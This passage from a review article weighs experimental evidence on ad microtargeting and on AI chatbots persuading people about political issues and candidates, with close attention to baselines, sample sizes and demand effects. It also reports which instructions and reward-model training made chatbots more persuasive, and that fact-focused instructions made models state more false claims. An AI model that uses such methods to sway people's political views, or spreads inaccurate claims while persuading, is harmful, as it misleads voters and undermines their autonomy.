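| Crossword app, clicks | 1.52% | 1.11% (mismatched) | 37% | 413 |
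| Crossword app, installs | 0.66% | 0.51% (mismatched) | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game, installs | 0.37% | 0.32% (company's usual ad) | 15% | 50 |

The 50% figure comes from the beauty retailer's campaign, in which 238 of about 1.58 million people bought something after a matched ad and 152 of about 1.55 million did after a mismatched one. That is one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Matching still benefited the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to clicks in this campaign.

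The same counts can be used to compare matching with showing everyone the best single ad. The retailer's ad for introverts produced 15.9 purchases per 100,000 introverts and 11.4 per 100,000 extraverts. The ad for extraverts produced 8.1 and 14.4, respectively. With audiences of equal size, matching yields 15.1 purchases per 100,000, while showing everyone the introverts' ad yields 13.6. By this comparison, the gain from matching is 11% rather than 54%, and even that 11% depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, which could be due to chance.

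In the crossword campaign, matching ads to personality had no advantage in installs over showing everyone the ad written for people low in openness to experience (a taste for novelty), because that ad had the higher install rate with both audiences. Each audience did click more often on the ad written for it. With audiences of equal size, matching produces about 14% more clicks than the better single ad, compared with 37% more than mismatched ads. Of the three campaigns, only the one for the puzzle game used an ordinary ad as its baseline. It showed one new ad to an audience that was introverted on average, so some of the ad's advantage may have come from better writing. Matz and colleagues present further analysis to argue that better writing was not the whole explanation.

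Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 on different grounds, that nobody had randomly assigned users to ads. The researchers defined each audience, but Facebook's software chose which users in that audience saw each ad, and it is designed to select people likely to respond. A platform can therefore show each ad to a different mix of users, which Braun and Schwartz (2021) call "divergent delivery", and this makes a comparison between ads unreliable.

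A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two ads are equally persuasive, and that keen shoppers buy at a rate of 0.03% and everyone else at 0.005%. If the platform shows the matched ad to an audience with 40% keen shoppers and the mismatched ad to one with 20%, the purchase rates are 0.015% and 0.010%, respectively. The matched ad appears to sell 50% more, even though matching it to personality had no effect.

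Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. It would bias the comparison only if it found more keen shoppers for matched ads than for other ads, because finding them equally well for every ad would raise all the rates together. The effects also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. But Facebook chooses users on far more information than the researchers could adjust for, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

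### Choosing among ready-made political ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used the baseline that matters most to a campaign. According to MIT News, they ran survey experiments in two phases in 2022. In the first, more than 23,000 participants watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about a policy, either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or universal basic income. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict from the answers which ad would work best on which kind of person.

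In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants were randomly assigned to receive the basic information, the ad with the best average result, a randomly chosen ad, or the ad that the model picked for them using one to four personal characteristics. Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad with the best average result. Adding others, such as age or moral values, brought no further benefit.

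One likely reason is that each added characteristic splits the first-phase participants into smaller groups, leaving less data to work out what suits each group. Real campaigns face a worse version of this problem. David Rand, one of the paper's authors, told MIT News that a company can see whether someone bought its product, while campaigns find it hard to learn whether an ad changed anyone's vote.

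The gain varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. That experiment simulated a less common situation, in which the campaign could try to change different attitudes in different people. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the paper's conclusion that this targeting did no better than giving everyone a single pretested ad on the same issue, though it clearly beat untested ads. Targeting here would therefore have helped a campaign a good deal, but only if the campaign didn't already test its ads.

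Targeting tends to look more effective when it is compared with a random ad. Six days before the 2020 US presidential election, Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* showed 1,416 people one of five real ads attacking Joe Biden, picked at random. A model trained on their answers then chose an ad for each of 845 later participants. Across the whole sample, targeting had no detectable effect. Among the 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points.

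An average over everybody can hide an effect on the people a campaign most wants to reach. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this argument about research on digital platforms in general. But subgroups are small, and a simple comparison within a group of 586 can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Statistically significant estimates of 7 or 9 points are therefore probably too high.

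Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of the effect to better matching and 2% to showing the stronger ads more often. The share left after a comparison with the best single ad could be smaller than 98%. In the two-message example, targeting shows A and B equally often, so the same method would attribute all 1.25 points to matching, even though the campaign could have gained 0.25 points by sending everyone A.

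### Messages that a language model writes for each person

Choosing among five ads limits how well an ad can fit a person, but a language model can write a new one for each reader. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a website that sent participants' answers about themselves to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which immediately wrote a tailored message of about 200 words. Other participants read a message tailored to the wrong attributes or the best generic message GPT-4 could write.

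Averaged over four political issues, the generic message moved people by 6.20 scale points compared with a control group, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points for the gain from tailoring, so the data are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

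Results on support for NATO show how much the baseline matters. Correctly tailored messages moved people by 5.62 points, wrongly tailored ones by 0.96, and the generic message by 8.37. A study with only the two tailored groups would have reported that personalisation made messages almost six times as effective, even though the generic message moved people more than either.

Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person hardly helped. Each extra attribute, up to nine, added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments on these issues may be strong for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been wrong about what each group believed, or reduced it to a stereotype that put readers off. Participants were also slightly more likely to think an AI had written the tailored messages. Argyle and colleagues also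 found no detectable benefit from tailoring, and most of their AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 scale points whether tailored or not.

Psychologists who tailor messages to personality report more success, though they often use a different measure. Simchon and colleagues asked British participants to rate the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5, and tested whether people gave higher ratings to ads that suited their level of openness. With real Facebook ads, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader. It fell by 0.03 with ads rewritten by ChatGPT and by 0.01 with ads rewritten by an older model, GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result was just short of significance.

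Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they count a person as persuaded when the rating crosses the midpoint of the scale, which doesn't necessarily mean the person changed their mind about the policy. They defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, meaning that one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. The writer Stafford adds in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that how good an ad was mattered far more than whether it fitted the reader.

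In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages about phones, trainers, exercise and climate action on 1,788 people in total. In their first experiment, participants saw two iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities and marked which they preferred. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and the pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not agreeableness. In a larger repeat, the preferences were weaker but still clear, and they did not change noticeably when participants learned that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. These experiments again compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and a good generic ad might have beaten both.

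Two members of that team, Teeny and Matz, wrote to the journal that had published the GPT-4 experiment. They argued that the experiment's messages were barely personalised, and that a null result was to be expected when using simple demographic facts without richer psychological data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually get data on them. They also pointed out that they had measured attitude change, which several of the studies cited against them had not. Both sides agreed that the experiment does not show that AI personalisation can't work.

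### Personalised debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 Americans to debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on a topic and side picked at random. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

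People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure is the same odds ratio converted to a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812), leaving out cases in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, so it is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded.

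In percentage points, the gain depends on how many people would have agreed anyway. The outcome here is reaching any chosen level of agreement with the opponent:

| Share who reach it after debating a human | Share after debating personalised GPT-4 | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 (2.3 to 12.5) |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 (4.0 to 19.5) |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 (5.8 to 22.3) |

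These gains combine the effects of replacing a human opponent with a machine and of giving the opponent personal information. GPT-4 without personal information had 21.9% higher odds than a human, which was not a significant difference. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives an odds ratio of about 1.49 for personalisation alone, and the reported P value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.02 to 2.2. From a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 1.49 is a gain of about 10 percentage points, with an interval from less than 1 to about 18.

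In a simpler analysis in the same paper, personalised GPT-4 had an advantage over a human of 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale (interval 3 to 15). Part of that gap arose because debates in the other conditions tended to push people away from their opponent's position, apparently because arguing for an assigned side hardened their views. Everyone took part in a debate, so the experiment didn't measure how far GPT-4 moved people compared with no conversation.

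Salvi and colleagues could not explain why personal information helped. The personalised and ordinary GPT-4 texts were very similar in style, and the researchers suspect that the information helped by changing which issues GPT-4 raised.

### Reconciling the results

A favourable baseline explains much of the success of the personality studies. It can't explain the debate result, because Salvi and colleagues compared personalised GPT-4 with ordinary GPT-4. Better personal data can't explain it either, since GPT-4 received only six demographic facts in the debates and up to nine in the experiment that found no benefit.

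The difference in format is a more plausible explanation. In a debate, a model can use what it knows about a person to choose each reply, while it can tailor a written message only once. However, Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction either, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found only a small gain from personalisation in conversation in their 19-model chatbot study.

The remaining difference is sample size. Each GPT-4 condition in the debate study had 150 participants. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points again, a simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Detecting 1 point would take around 9,800 people per group. Significant effects found in small studies are usually overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 participants,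 so they could estimate the gain more precisely. A true benefit of about half a scale point from tailoring on demographic facts would fit both experiments, and seems a better guess than either zero or the debate study's headline estimate.

These experiments are out of date as tests of what AI can do. The debates took place between December 2023 and April 2024 and used GPT-4, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* notes that early experiments cast doubt on the advantage of AI microtargeting, but considers more recent evidence stronger. An assistant that remembers months of conversation would have a record of which arguments a person had accepted or rejected, which a list of demographic facts doesn't include.

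Better models may not make targeting more valuable, because they also write better generic messages. Targeting's advantage over the best single message grows only if tailored messages improve faster, and that depends on how much people differ in what persuades them.

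## Experiments with AI-written messages and chatbots

Most of a chatbot's measured effect comes from arguments it could make to anyone. In their 19-model study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots without personal information about users moved them by 8.5 scale points, and that adding this information increased the effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The bigger disagreements are about how much the 8.5-point effect depends on the model, its instructions and the topic, and whether a person could do as well.

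### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants, usually from a paid survey panel such as Prolific, rate their agreement with a political statement, often from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each of them to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group.
3. The chatbot argues for a position that the researchers gave it in hidden instructions. In the 19-model study, participants had to send at least two messages and could send up to ten.
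4. Participants rate the same statement again.

Researchers then compare the groups' final ratings, allowing for where each person started:

final rating = constant + *b* × first rating + effect × (1 for the chatbot group, 0 for the control group)

The first rating makes the estimate much more precise. If the correlation between first and final ratings is *r*, the experiment needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,090 people per group using final ratings alone, but only about 210 using both ratings if *r* is 0.9. But people who answer the same question before and after hearing one side of an argument can easily guess what the study is about.

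These experiments differ most in their control groups. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had no neutral group in its experiments on candidates. In the first, on the 2024 US presidential election, every participant talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and 2.1 points more likely than they had been before the conversation. The 3.1-point difference combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so it overstates what one chatbot can do. The 2.1-point change involves only one chatbot, but there is no control group to show how answers would have changed anyway.

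### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The 19-model study ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults. Hackenburg and colleagues took the first ten issues from YouGov polls, choosing those with moderate public support so that opinions had room to change. They later added more YouGov topics, as well as statements drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The figures for written messages are close to the 6.2 points that Hackenburg and Margetts found for GPT-4's best generic message.

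The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. With supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The second method used a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. A version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

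The reward model added only 0.6 points to commercial models, which started from a higher baseline of 9.8. One reason may be that their draft replies were more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose between. Developers' updates made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although outsiders can't tell what OpenAI changed.

The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions, seven of which recommended a particular technique. Chatbots given the eighth, which only told them to be as persuasive as they could, moved people by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the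 listener's values, and deep canvassing, which means asking people about their experiences and listening without judgement.

To see why facts helped, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions. But the researchers randomly assigned instructions and models, not numbers of claims, and a chatbot that makes more claims may also write more, sound more confident or stay closer to the subject.

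More claims also meant more false ones. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

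The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims had no detectable association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A simple explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of true ones.

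### Candidates and a ballot measure

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway people on upcoming votes. Between August and November 2024, they had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot about Harris and Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that the conversations shifted people's preference between the two candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. A smaller experiment, with about 500 people in Massachusetts, concerned a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A referee for *Nature* summarised its effects as roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup.

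The team repeated the candidate experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table compares people who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate with people who talked to one supporting the main rival.

| Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for them, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, US | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| Donald Trump, US | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
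| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a file headed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In one reply, the researchers describe the Canadian and Polish effects as two to three times the size of those in the US presidential experiment, and in another as an order of magnitude larger. The effects on voting intention were between 2.8 and 4.4 times the American ones, which is much closer to the first description.

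Lin and colleagues suggest that the effects on views of Harris and Trump were small because Americans had already heard a great deal about the candidates, above all Trump, so a few more facts made little difference. The same team got much larger effects in Massachusetts that autumn on a different subject, which supports this explanation and counts against the idea that Americans are simply harder for a chatbot to persuade. Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics also changed their views less, as expected if prior information makes new arguments less persuasive.

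The referees also suggested a ceiling effect, since someone who already rates a candidate at 100 can't go any higher. Stated likelihood of voting clearly had a ceiling. Among Harris supporters who weren't already certain to vote, the pro-Harris chatbot raised it by 5.2 points relative to the pro-Trump one, but among those who were certain, the difference was only 0.5 points. However, the typical Canadian or Polish participant was also certain or almost certain to vote, so this ceiling can't explain the difference between countries. One referee wondered whether voters might switch more readily where there are more than two large parties, but no experiment has tested that.

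The reports also show how the paper's explanation of persuasion changed. The first version relied on correlations to argue that chatbots worked by being polite, factual and responsive to each person. After a referee objected that this did not establish cause, the team added experiments in Canada and Poland that removed one technique at a time. In Poland, neither forbidding the chatbot to personalise its arguments nor removing all the advice about how to persuade made a significant difference. Forbidding facts and evidence made it less persuasive in both countries. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Poilievre, increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by 2.5 points when it could not use facts and evidence.

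One referee called the no-facts instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The instructions banned critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts, and one version had the model focus on a candidate's qualifications without being specific about them. Some of the loss could therefore come from a generally worse conversation. In Poland, the effect on voting intention also did not differ significantly between sets of instructions. The 19-model study strengthens the case for facts because it found a benefit from adding them.

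### AI against skilled human persuaders

If facts persuade, AI has an advantage over people because it can write hundreds of words in a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy statements and were then matched live with either an AI or a human persuader, without learning which. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all given the instructions that had worked best in the earlier study, which were to use facts. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

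The human persuaders were much stronger than in most earlier research. The team found talented amateurs by holding a tournament for 1,154 people and keeping roughly the best tenth. It also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. A later experiment included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

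| Persuaders | Effect against control, in scale points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The best performers in every group except the ordinary people could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI's average.

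Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked better for Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. In their first round, the debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly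 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect, or 0.17 points per claim removed. The 19-model study found a larger effect, 0.3 points per claim, in conversations with far fewer claims. Diminishing returns would explain the difference. If the number of claims accounts for the whole 4.2 points and each tripling adds about the same amount, gaining another 4.2 points would take more than 110 claims in one conversation.

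The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. The coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI that made 12 claims per conversation, though their reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made only about five. When an analysis of all the conversations controlled for the number of claims, people were, if anything, slightly more persuasive than AI, by 1.4 points (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Debaters may have chosen better claims or argued each one more effectively.

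The chat software also handicapped the human persuaders. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send long messages quickly, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its lead the AI would keep against such a worker. It also tested only strangers communicating by text, so it can't show how AI compares with a friend or a doorstep canvasser.

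### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

By contrast, a meta-analysis published the year before found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2. Even AI's smallest lead in the later experiments is outside that interval.

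The two sets of studies mostly compared different things. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message, often under 200 words long, so the AI had little chance to overwhelm them with information. Given how the slowed-down AI performed, one would expect a tie. Another two comparisons came from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, which compared a chatbot with human campaign material rather than with a person who could reply. That study supplied 48% of all participants.

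The models were also older. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between generations of models, but the effects of model and format are almost impossible to separate in their data. All the comparisons that used the oldest models tested single messages, and all those that used the newest tested conversations.

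The studies also measured different outcomes. Two comparisons measured how effective people thought a vaccination message was, and another measured whether participants followed advice in a quiz. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed model, format and topic together, they found that AI was more persuasive relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit noise. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason not to trust it.

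### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues' 2025 study found a chatbot and a human video about equally persuasive on immigration. Chen, Kalla and Le, who all worked on that study, then tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In the first experiment, run in August 2025, four chatbots argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. On average, they increased the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds.

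Better models are the most likely reason for the change. In the 2025 study, an older chatbot raised support on the same tuition question by about 13 percentage points, close to the video's effect in the newer experiment. The 2025 study's main comparison found the chatbot and video tied on an index of three questions, while the newer paper's main comparison counts supporters on one. That difference might affect the chatbot's lead over the video, but it can't explain why chatbots did better than before on the same question. Differences in participants or instructions could account for part of the improvement.

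Evidence on the second issue, a higher minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le instead used an estimate from the 2025 study, in which a human advertisement raised opposition by 9.7 percentage points. They adjusted this to 5.9 to match the new participants. The chatbots raised opposition by an average of 13.6 points, more than either figure.

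A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but had no human comparison. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 26% of people when it argued for the liberal position and 12% when it argued for the conservative one, relative to the control group. All four chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. Chatbots may argue the liberal side better, or the conservatives who join survey panels may be easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a participant's opinion determined which side the chatbot took.

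Counting supporters can also change which model looks better. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 increased the share of supporters by 12.7 percentage points and GPT-4.1 by 11.7, but Grok 4 did worse on the full five-point scale. Counting supporters favours a chatbot that works on people near the middle. Chen, Kalla and Le call their shares of people "scale points", which makes it easy to mistake a 20-point increase in supporters for a 20-point move along a 0 to 100 scale.

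The comparison also gave the chatbots more time than the advertisement. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The result therefore applies to conversations and advertisements as campaigns might use them, and doesn't show that the chatbots would be more persuasive if both received the same amount of attention.

### Instructions to use more facts

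Chen, Kalla and Le gave half their chatbots the same instructions about facts and evidence that had worked best in the 19-model study, and a plain instruction to persuade to the rest. Overall, the fact-based instructions brought no benefit, because their effect depended on the model:

| Model | Plain instructions: increase in people who agree, in percentage points | Fact-based instructions |
|---|---|---|
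| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates for the other four models are less certain, but GPT-5 shows the same pattern in a separate experiment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained the most from fact-based instructions in the 19-model study, so the pattern is not a fixed trait of OpenAI's models.

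The instructions may have disrupted habits that made newer GPT models more persuasive. With plain instructions, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by contacting a representative. People changed their opinions much more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those with more sources and numbers. But a chatbot may suggest calling a politician because the person already seems convinced, in which case the persuasion caused the suggestion. In Lin and colleagues' correlations, explicit calls to vote were instead among the less persuasive techniques. Only an experiment that randomly assigns calls to action could settle whether they change opinions.

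Topic may also matter. Tuition fees and the minimum wage are familiar subjects of debate in America, whereas the 19-model study averaged over 707 issues, many of which participants had probably thought about less. New facts should be more persuasive on those issues. But topic can't be the full explanation, because the same instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive on tuition fees and the minimum wage.

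These results leave some doubt about how persuasive GPT-5.4 could have been in the contest with the debaters, because it always had fact-based instructions. If those instructions affect it as they affected GPT-5, plain instructions would have made it more persuasive and its lead larger.

### Conversation against a single message

Argyle and colleagues found that conversation was no more persuasive than one static argument, while the 19-model study found a clear advantage for conversation. The simplest explanation is that the advantage was too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. In the larger study, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Most of Argyle and colleagues' messages moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, so a similar proportional gain would add only 1 to 2 points. Detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about 4,400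 people per group if researchers use only final ratings, or about 830 if they also have a very good measure of earlier opinion.

The 19-model result also doesn't show that interaction itself persuades. The static message was 200 words long and the conversation lasted nine minutes, so people who chatted had more to read and more time to think. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests that quantity matters. It still answered people's objections for just over six turns on average, but its effect fell by almost a third when its messages became short. A cleaner test would compare a conversation with an essay containing the same number of words and claims.

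Both results would follow if conversation persuades mainly by getting people to take in more arguments. Chatting would then add little to a short message that already contains the main points, but it would add more when the chatbot can present dozens of further points and the person keeps reading.

### Answers given to please the researchers

Participants who guess an experiment's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it would add to the measured effect of any persuasive chatbot, since the control group is given no argument to agree with.

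This bias should matter less when both groups hear an argument. Suppose people add *D* points to their final rating out of politeness. The comparison with a neutral chat then gives the true effect plus *D*, but *D* cancels out in a comparison between two persuaders. The bias is therefore less likely to distort AI's lead over the debaters, or the difference between the fast and slow AI, than the headline effect of about 13 points.

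The ordinary people in the same contest provide a rough upper limit for *D*. They moved participants by 4.7 points, including any politeness. If participants were equally willing to please either kind of partner, and the ordinary people's arguments didn't backfire, politeness can account for at most 4.7 of the AI's 12.9 points, and at least 8.2 must have some other source. The limit would be too low if the AI's long, one-sided messages made the study's purpose more obvious. Part of the effect was also still detectable when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and politeness at the end of a chat is unlikely to last for months.

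Participants' willingness to agree out of politeness may also depend on the subject. Someone with no firm opinion about psychedelics can agree with a courteous chatbot more easily than a committed Trump supporter can move towards Harris, because the Trump supporter has a position to give up. Some of the gap between the two American experiments could therefore come from differences in politeness, which would look the same in the results as differences in how much participants already knew.

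## Whether people act on the change, and how long it lasts

Moving a slider to report an opinion at the end of a chat takes a participant no effort. Campaigns want signatures, money and votes, often weeks after the conversation. Almost all research on AI persuasion has asked about opinions instead, usually within minutes, and some of it has not measured opinions at all.

### Ratings, clicks and stated intentions

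The easiest substitute for measuring persuasion is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes research in which people rated GPT-3's vaccine messages higher than official American ones, but these ratings don't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

Simchon and colleagues defended such ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes, the same figure that *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found across 40 studies. But a correlation across people can arise without any persuasion. Suppose supporters of a policy rate an ad for it at 80 and the policy itself at 85, while opponents rate the ad at 40 and the policy at 20. Ratings of the ad would then correlate strongly with attitudes toward the policy, even if the ad changed nobody's mind.

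A campaign choosing between two ads needs to know whether the higher-rated one changes more minds. Chen and colleagues cite research in which perceived effectiveness rarely matched actual effectiveness. Professional experience doesn't seem to help people predict a message's effect either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a test with 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, in which people who worked for campaigns, pollsters and advocacy groups predicted the messages' effects no better than laypeople.

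Clicks measure curiosity more than agreement. Before Chen and colleagues offered Meta users $1 to talk to their chatbot, they ran an advertisement that offered no payment. It produced 650 clicks but only 55 conversations in which the user typed anything, or about one for every 12 clicks.

A stated intention is closer to what a campaign wants, but it is still a survey answer. Lin and colleagues' results on candidates are based on how participants said they would vote in an upcoming election.

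### Signing real petitions

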